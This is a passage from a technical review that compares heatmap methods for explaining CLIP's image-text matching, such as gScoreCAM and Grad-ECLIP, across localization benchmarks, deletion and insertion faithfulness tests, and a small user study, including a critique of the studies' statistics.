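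The results also varied with the share of the image that the target covers. gScoreCAM had higher overlap than ScoreCAM for targets covering up to a third of the image, but ScoreCAM had higher overlap for those covering more than two thirds. ScoreCAM tends to produce large, rather noisy hot areas, which fit large objects well. Grad-CAM's hot areas tend to be too small.

On COCO, 94 percent of the samples are in the group for the smallest objects and only 210 are in the group for the largest, so the overall score is nearly the same as that first group's score. The smallest-object group includes everything from a distant ball to a person who fills a third of the frame, so its score is a poor measure of how well the maps locate tiny objects.

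A further test used ten kinds of scenery, such as sky, sea and road, from the ADE20K dataset. On RN50x16, the average IoU was 0.216 for gScoreCAM, 0.190 for ScoreCAM and 0.141 for Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that gScoreCAM is also best for large targets. These scores are compatible with their seemingly contradictory result for the largest group, because the scenery covers only 17.5 percent of the image on average and most of it would probably count as small in the earlier comparison. ScoreCAM may still be the better choice when the target fills most of the picture.

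### The pointing game and mask overlap

For Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues used 12,419 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object, from the validation set of ImageNet-S. Masks allow several measures that need no box:

- The pointing game counts a hit if the hottest pixel lies inside the object.
- The energy pointing game is the share of the map's total heat that lies inside the object.
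- Mask IoU turns the map into an outline with a threshold and measures its overlap with the true outline.
- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that this outline correctly assigns to object or background.
- Average precision ranks the pixels from hottest to coldest and measures how consistently the object's pixels come first, over all thresholds.

These measures favor different kinds of map. Take an image of four cells in which the object covers the first two, and two maps with a threshold of 0.5:

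| | Heat in the four cells | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow map | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 | Hit | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Broad map | 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | Hit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The narrow map highlights none of the background but misses half of the object. The broad map extends into the background, but applying a threshold removes the excess and leaves a perfect outline of the object.

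Zhao and colleagues compared Grad-ECLIP with methods including Grad-CAM, GAE, MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery. CLIP Surgery changes the structure of CLIP's image encoder, then compares the features at each location with the text. M2IB uses optimization to find compressed versions of the image and text features that preserve the match between image and text.

| | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Average precision | Pixel accuracy | Mask IoU |
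|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1845 | 0.3154 | 0.4050 | 0.5457 | 0.1251 |
| GAE | 0.4706 | 0.4438 | 0.4072 | 0.4765 | 0.0890 |
| M2IB | 0.2640 | 0.3557 | 0.4003 | 0.6194 | 0.1474 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.4041 | 0.1408 | 0.4557 | 0.7180 | 0.2481 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.5759 | 0.3983 | 0.4608 | 0.7546 | 0.3471 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.8899 | 0.5997 | 0.5662 | 0.7056 | 0.2869 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weight | 0.8356 | 0.4409 | 0.5163 | 0.7365 | 0.3314 |

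Grad-ECLIP's hottest pixel was on the object in 89 percent of the images, against 58 percent for CLIP Surgery, a difference of about 3,900 images. Grad-ECLIP also had the largest share of heat on the object and the best average precision, while CLIP Surgery had the better mask IoU and pixel accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives high values to all of an object's pixels but also puts more heat outside it. CLIP Surgery's maps are like the broad map in the small example, and Grad-ECLIP's are like the narrow one.

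Grad-CAM scores very low in the pointing game: its hottest pixel missed the object in more than four out of five pictures, although ImageNet objects are usually large and central. Yet its average precision is practically the same as GAE's, and its mask IoU is higher. Most of the heat was evidently placed no worse than GAE's, but the peak was in the wrong place. This fits the stray bright spots that Zhao and colleagues saw in their Grad-CAM maps. One hot patch outside the object is enough to cause a miss in the pointing game, but it hardly affects a measure that ranks all the pixels.

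Zhao and colleagues report no centered-blob baseline. Such a blob is hottest in the middle of the image, which will often lie on the object in these photographs, so part of Grad-ECLIP's 0.89 may be easy to achieve. This doesn't affect the ranking of the methods.

### What the spatial weight gains and costs

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight. Adding the weight raised the pointing game by 5 points, the energy pointing game by 16 and average precision by 5, but lowered mask IoU by more than 4 points and pixel accuracy by 3. The weight removes heat around the object, but it also reduces heat on parts of the object that are less similar to the class token's query. Those parts may then fall below the threshold.

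The table also shows that Grad-ECLIP keeps more than nine tenths of its pointing-game advantage over Grad-CAM without its spatial weight. It scored 0.8356 without the weight, compared with 0.8899 for the full method and 0.1845 for Grad-CAM. The value vectors alone can't explain the improvement, because MaskCLIP uses them too and scored only 0.4041. The main difference between MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weight is the gradient, which subtracts part of each patch's similarity to the whole image. Zhao and colleagues don't test that subtraction separately, but the result is what one would expect if it removed heat from the background.

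The spatial weight matters more in the energy pointing game, which measures the share of heat that falls on the object. Zhao and colleagues write that both versions of Grad-ECLIP outperform the other methods on this test, but only the full version has a clear lead. The version without the weight scored 0.4409, slightly less than GAE's 0.4438.

Grad-ECLIP is therefore better with its spatial weight for identifying which object a text refers to. Outlining the object, for example to train a segmentation network, works better without the weight or with CLIP Surgery, which takes 2.9 seconds per image, nearly 180 times as long as Grad-ECLIP.

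### Why the two benchmarks cannot be joined

gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP each beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin, and it is tempting to use Grad-CAM as a common yardstick. gScoreCAM's box accuracy on COCO is 1.8 times Grad-CAM's, and Grad-ECLIP's pointing score is 4.8 times Grad-CAM's. But almost everything else differs between the two tests:

| | gScoreCAM benchmark | Grad-ECLIP benchmark |
|---|---|---|
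| Encoder | RN50x16, with some tests on ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| Grid | 12 × 12 or 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 |
| Images | ImageNet-v2, COCO, PartImageNet | ImageNet-S |
| Labels | Boxes | Masks |
| Grad-CAM's features | Last grid before attention pooling | Patch tokens from the second-to-last block |

Ratios to Grad-CAM's score can't be compared between the two benchmarks, because the ratio for the same method can vary widely. GAE, which appears in both, scores between 1.1 and 1.2 times as high as Grad-CAM in Chen and colleagues' tests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it scores 2.6 times as high on the pointing game, the same on average precision and 0.7 times as high on mask IoU.

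Neither paper tests gScoreCAM against Grad-ECLIP. Chen and colleagues published before Grad-ECLIP existed, and Zhao and colleagues excluded methods that score masked images, such as gScoreCAM, from their numerical tests because of the computing time. Grad-ECLIP also works on CLIP's ResNets, so one could compare the two directly by running both on RN50x16 and measuring box accuracy on COCO. This would be a useful test of Grad-ECLIP, whose localization scores come only from a transformer and from pictures with one main object. It would also be fairer to gScoreCAM than a test on a transformer, where gScoreCAM performs worst.

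### Comparisons by other researchers

Later work has not yet filled this gap. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) covers all three methods, but its figures for them match those in the two original papers, sometimes rounded or truncated. The differences between the benchmarks therefore remain, and the COCO table lists Grad-CAM on RN50x16 beside gScoreCAM on ViT-B/32.

TCLIP compares every word's final features with every patch's final features. To get around the coarse patch grid, it shifts the image slightly in different directions to make 25 maps, then averages them after removing extreme values. On ViT-B/32 it reached a box accuracy of 19.07 percent on COCO, compared with the 12.73 percent cited for gScoreCAM on the same encoder. The encoder therefore allows more accurate localization than gScoreCAM achieves with it. TCLIP is less suitable for explaining the matching score,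 though, because the score doesn't use the patches' final features.

On ImageNet-S, TCLIP had a mask IoU of 0.3817 and an average precision of 0.6295, both better than any method in Zhao and colleagues' table. Khan and Lee also claim the best pointing game result for TCLIP, at 0.775, but they leave Grad-ECLIP out of that comparison, although they include it in their mask IoU table. Grad-ECLIP scored higher in the pointing game, at 0.8899, and had a higher energy score, at 0.5997 against TCLIP's 0.445. Part of these differences may come from the encoders, since TCLIP ran on ViT-B/32 and Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/16.

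In *Q-GroundCAM*, Rajabi and Košecká (2024) ran gScoreCAM on CLIP, but to compare CLIP with other models rather than to compare mapping methods. They used Grad-CAM for the other models, which were two sizes of BLIP and a version of ALBEF trained with labelled boxes. The texts were phrases from captions in Flickr30K Entities, and descriptions in RefCOCO+ that each pick out one object.

They criticize the pointing game because it ignores everything except the hottest point, and several points may be equally hot. For the larger BLIP model, 965 of 14,481 phrases in Flickr30K Entities had top points both inside and outside the labelled box. gScoreCAM's maps had no such ties. As an alternative, Rajabi and Košecká propose a score based on the heat inside the box, $h_{in}$, and the heat outside it, $h_{out}$. They take the logarithm of the ratio and then apply the sigmoid function, but the two steps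 largely cancel:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\log \frac{h_{in}}{h_{out}}\Big) = \frac{h_{in}}{h_{in} + h_{out}}$$

The score is the share of the map's heat that falls inside the box, so it is the energy pointing game with a box in place of a mask.

| | Flickr30K: pointing game (%) | Flickr30K: heat in box | Flickr30K: IoU | RefCOCO+ (test A): pointing game (%) | RefCOCO+ (test A): heat in box | RefCOCO+ (test A): IoU |
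|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, smaller | 60.08 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 67.90 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BLIP, larger | 71.43 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 67.27 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CLIP with gScoreCAM | 75.41 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 63.36 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ALBEF, trained with boxes | 87.69 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 78.81 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The IoU here compares the labelled box with all the pixels whose heat is above 0.5. gScoreCAM had the highest IoU on both datasets, above even that of the model trained with boxes. But more than half of its heat lay outside the box, and its pointing score on the test A images of RefCOCO+ was the lowest of the four. Maps with broad hot areas would produce this combination. Because the model and the heatmap method change together, the comparison can't show whether the high overlap and the heat outside the box come from gScoreCAM or from CLIP.

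### Medical images

Medical researchers have used these maps to find organs and signs of disease without training on outlines. *MedCLIP-SAM* (Koleilat, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2024) applied gScoreCAM to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on biomedical images and their captions, and combined it with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which draws precise outlines from a rough location. An accuracy score for such a system measures the map and SAM together. SAM can correct blurred edges, so a heatmap method with a poor mask IoU may still work well in this system if its hot area is in the right place.

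The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of heatmap method. Zhao and colleagues made Grad-ECLIP maps of a chest X-ray with OpenAI's CLIP and with a version trained further on X-rays and their descriptions. The text described clearly defined opacities (pale areas that can indicate disease) in one lobe of the lung. The map covered the whole lobe with the original CLIP and the abnormal area with the retrained version. This is a single example, but both maps used the same method, so the improvement must have come from the model. A poor map of a medical image may therefore mean that CLIP hasn't learned the medical term, which a better heatmap method would not fix.

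## Deletion, insertion and user tests: do the maps show what the score depends on?

A heatmap can outline a dog perfectly even if CLIP relied on other parts of the picture to match it with "dog". Researchers test a map's faithfulness by altering the regions it ranks highest and measuring how CLIP's results change. Grad-ECLIP does well in such tests, but two studies have conflicting results on whether its spatial weight helps.

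### How the tests work

A deletion test starts from the original image:

1. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image and rank the pixels from hottest to coldest.
2. Replace the hottest pixels with a fill, such as random values.
3. Run CLIP on the altered image and record whether it still picks the right class.
4. Repeat with the next-hottest pixels.

An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the original pixels, again beginning with the hottest. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Zhao and colleagues average the accuracy over all the steps of each test and subtract one average from the other, which gives insertion minus deletion (IMD):

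$$\mathrm{IMD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{ins}^{(n)} - \mathrm{Acc}_{del}^{(n)}\big)$$

The deletion and insertion tests change 0.5 percent of the pixels at each step, about the area of one patch in ViT-B/16. They stop after 100 steps, so they cover only the half of the image with the highest map values.

The maps are meant to explain the matching score, which can change without affecting accuracy. Suppose a picture scores 0.30 for "boat" and 0.28 for "ship", and hiding the water lowers both by 0.04. CLIP still picks "boat", so accuracy doesn't change, although the "boat" score has dropped by more than a tenth. Some researchers track the model's output instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, plots the model's confidence and changes whole patches at each step instead of single pixels.

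### What the fill and the step size can distort

Every fill produces images unlike those CLIP trained on. Random values add a noisy texture, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing content. A fill can also reveal what was deleted, since removing a dog exactly along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, describes a gentler version that replaces deleted pixels with the average color and starts insertion from a blurred copy of the picture. The blurred copy already shows the rough layout, so insertion measures only what the details add. Changing the fill can change which method scores best, as *Back to the Baseline* found for an ordinary classifier.

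Large steps hide the order of the pixels within each step. A step of 10 percent covers about 20 patches in ViT-B/16, so two maps with the same top 20 patches get the same result at the first step, even if they rank those patches differently.

The meaning of a zero IMD depends on how much of the image the test changes. Suppose a test changes pixels in random order, with the same fill for deletion and insertion, and accuracy is 0.7 times the visible share of the image. Over the whole image, both curves average 0.35 and IMD is zero. Over the first half of the pixels, deletion averages 0.525 and insertion 0.175, so IMD is −0.35. A map with a negative IMD in Zhao and colleagues' test could therefore still be better than a random order. But scattered noise can ruin a picture long before half of it is gone, which would raise the random order's IMD.

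The obvious remedy is to run a random order as a control, which Zhao and colleagues don't report. *endoExplain* (2026) included this control when it tested five kinds of class activation map on classifiers of colonoscopy images. In the 172 images with high scores, deleting the regions that the maps ranked highest lowered the score by an average of 0.518 to 1.687, depending on the method. Random deletion lowered it by 1.906, more than any of the maps did. Without the control, all five methods would have appeared to find regions that mattered.

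### Results on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests with ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table gives the results, measured by top-1 accuracy, for maps made with the name of the correct class. Neither raw attention, which is the last layer's attention map, nor Rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, depends on the text.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | IMD |
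|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weight | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| GAE | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |

Grad-ECLIP's lead over CLIP Surgery comes almost entirely from the deletion test. On insertion the two are nearly equal, and CLIP Surgery is slightly ahead in two of the four versions of the test (top-1 or top-5 accuracy, with the correct or the predicted class as text). Zhao and colleagues say CLIP Surgery does worse on deletion because it gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions don't target the most important parts.

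Most of Grad-ECLIP's advantage over Grad-CAM doesn't depend on the spatial weight. IMD is −0.074 for Grad-CAM, 0.118 for Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight, and 0.137 with it. The comparison covers just one of the many ways to apply Grad-CAM to a transformer and doesn't test Grad-CAM on CLIP's ResNets.

When Zhao and colleagues made the maps for the class that CLIP predicted, IMD fell to 0.113 for Grad-ECLIP, 0.089 for Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weight, 0.051 for CLIP Surgery and −0.099 for Grad-CAM. Some decline is to be expected, because when CLIP mistakes a wolf for a husky, the map ranks the evidence for "husky" first, but the test counts only "wolf" as correct.

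The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for Grad-ECLIP's lead in IMD over the best competing method, but these p-values overstate the certainty. The tests pair the two methods' accuracies at each of the 100 steps and treat the pairs as independent observations, even though neighboring steps use nearly identical pictures. Comparing the methods image by image would be sounder, and with 50,000 images even small differences might well be statistically significant.

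### Which version of CLIP scored the altered images

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they fed the altered images into the original CLIP or the single-head version that produces the maps. It was almost certainly the original, because the single-head version classified only about 2 percent of intact images correctly, while accuracy in the deletion test averaged 24.6 percent as noise replaced up to half of each image.

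This partly answers the objection that the maps explain a different model. They predict which pixels the original CLIP's score depends on more accurately than GAE's maps do, even though GAE keeps all the heads.

### Matching images with captions

On COCO, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods with the same image-caption matching test that they used for the number of layers. The table shows IMD when only the first result counts:

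| | Finding the image | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weight | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| GAE | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| M2IB | −0.033 | 0.000 |
| CLIP Surgery | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −0.101 |

(The second column is computed from the paper's deletion and insertion scores, because its IMD table swaps two columns. The scores printed for finding the caption in first place belong to finding the image among the top five, and vice versa.)

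Grad-ECLIP has the best IMD but not the best score on every measure. When only a first-place ranking for the caption counts, MaskCLIP has a slightly better deletion score than Grad-ECLIP (0.152 against 0.155), and GAE has a slightly better insertion score (0.210 against 0.206). Neither these differences nor Grad-ECLIP's narrow leads when a top-five ranking counts are significant, even by the paper's generous p-values.

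The spatial weight matters much more on COCO than on ImageNet. Without it, Grad-ECLIP loses its lead and falls behind MaskCLIP in both columns. This may be because COCO's scenes contain more objects and more background, where the version without the weight tends to leave stray heat.

### Conflicting results for the spatial weight

Cui and Fan obtained the opposite result on ImageNet. Their experiment in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* was meant to show that their attention-based version gives the same maps as Grad-ECLIP, but they also ran both methods with and without the spatial weight. They used 1,000 images, ten steps, random values for deletion and a blank image for insertion. Averaging their ten steps gives figures that can be set beside Zhao and colleagues':

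| | Zhao: with weight | Zhao: without | Cui and Fan: with weight | Cui and Fan: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| Insertion | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.423 |
| IMD | 0.137 | 0.118 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

In Cui and Fan's test, the version without the weight did better at every step of both deletion and insertion. After five insertion steps, for example, CLIP classified 45.7 percent of the images correctly without the weight and 39.7 percent with it. That gap of 60 images in 1,000 is hard to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap, but they used 50 times as many images. Both results are therefore probably real, and some difference between the experiments must have changed which version did better.

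The fill can't be the cause, because both studies describe the same fills. The attention heads are also unlikely to be the cause, because both studies apparently scored the altered images with unmodified CLIP.

The step size is also an unlikely cause. Cui and Fan report steps of 10 percent, but ten such steps would have replaced every pixel during deletion and restored the whole image during insertion. Accuracy should then have ended near zero for deletion and at 71 percent for insertion, but it ended at 6 to 8 percent and 60 to 62 percent. Steps of 5 percent would fit these results much better. Ten of them would cover half the image, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, and the two studies' average accuracies are close.

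The encoder could be part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16, while Cui and Fan don't say which encoder they used for this experiment. If it was ViT-B/32, each map had 49 cells instead of 196, and a spatial weight that wrongly darkened one cell would have misplaced four times as many pixels.

Another possible explanation is the ReLU missing from Cui and Fan's formulas. Without it, the spatial weights can change the order of patches that count against the match with the text. For example, if two patches have sums $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ of −2 and −0.5, the second correctly ranks higher. But multiplying by spatial weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives −0.2 and −0.45, which puts the first higher. The ReLU would set both to zero, with or without the weights. But its absence affects only the colder part of the map, and the gap between the two versions already appears at the first step, among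 the hottest pixels.

The studies may also have computed the spatial weights differently. Cui and Fan normalized the keys, but Zhao and colleagues may have used the published formula, which doesn't include that step. Running both variants on the same 1,000 images with both encoders would probably resolve the conflict.

The weight improved the word maps in both studies. Zhao and colleagues removed or added one word at a time for five steps. Removing the weight lowered IMD from 0.030 to 0.001 for finding the image and from 0.077 to 0.025 for finding the caption. Cui and Fan removed five tokens from each caption in order of importance. The average cosine fell from 0.307 to 0.211 with the weight and to 0.220 without it, so the weighted maps were slightly better at finding the words that the score depended on.

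### Predicting the score of a partly hidden pair

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues independently tested Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/32 with 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. They hid random sets of patches and words together and recorded the resulting matching scores. They then added up the heat of the patches and words left visible and checked whether these sums ranked the altered pairs in the same order as the actual scores. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was about 0.5 for existing methods that give each patch and word a single value, including Grad-ECLIP and GAE.

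This test uses the matching score itself and doesn't depend on a single order of removal. It is also harder to pass, because the sum of a map's values has to track the score. Grad-ECLIP's values are not shares of the score, so there is no strong reason for their sum to do this. Its ReLU also removes negative values, so its maps can't show which patches would raise the score if removed.

Baniecki and colleagues' method, FIxLIP, did better by also giving a value to every pair of patches or words. For instance, the word "dog" and the patch showing a dog may raise the score only when both are visible. However, FIxLIP fits its values to the scores of partly hidden images and texts, which are what this test measures, and it used about two million such scores per explanation.

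Another test combined four images into one, paired it with a text that named up to four of the objects, and checked whether each method connected every word with the right part of the picture. Grad-ECLIP's score fell from 0.68 with one object named to 0.28 with all four, close to the random level of 0.25. GAE also fell to 0.28. A single heatmap for the whole text can show that four regions matter, but it can't show which word each region matches. Making a separate map for each word partly solves this, though each map then explains the score of a different text.

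Baniecki and colleagues also applied FIxLIP to SigLIP and SigLIP-2, two later models that, like CLIP, compare image and text embeddings, but they didn't test Grad-ECLIP on them.

### The missing test of gScoreCAM

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM only on localization, and Zhao and colleagues did not include it in their deletion and insertion tests. Its high box accuracy doesn't show that its maps highlight what the score depends on. In *endoExplain*, Eigen-CAM's maps overlapped best with the lesions, but deleting the regions they highlighted slightly raised the classifier's score on average across all 1,000 images.

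Results for the original ScoreCAM offer some indirect support. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that the faithfulness of class activation maps varies with the network and its settings, but that ScoreCAM's maps are more faithful than most. Those results don't come from CLIP, where channels that respond to written words or in other odd ways may affect the masked scores.

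A fair test would run Grad-CAM, gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP on RN50x16 with the same images, and delete or insert pixels in random order as a control. It should include a fill other than a blank image, because gScoreCAM chooses its channel weights by scoring images with blanked-out areas and would have an advantage if the test also blanked out areas.

### The user study

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether Grad-ECLIP's maps help people predict which of two captions CLIP will score as the better match for an image. Each of the 34 participants answered five such questions without maps and then five with a Grad-ECLIP map for each caption. Before each set, they saw a few examples with CLIP's actual scores.

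Correct answers rose from 115 to 136 of 170 (67.6 to 80.0 percent). Guessing would give 50 percent. The reported p-value of 0.032 is for a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also tests whether the maps confuse people, would give about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues always put the set with maps second so that the maps would not influence the answers given without them. But by then, participants had answered five questions and seen two rounds of examples with CLIP's scores, so they might have improved even without maps. The ten images swapped between the two sets from one participant to the next, which rules out easier images as the cause of any improvement but does not rule out practice.

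A control group that answered both sets without maps would show how much people improve through practice alone. The study also tested no other kind of map, so even if the maps helped, it can't show that Grad-ECLIP's maps help more than Grad-CAM's or a plain outline of the objects named in each caption.
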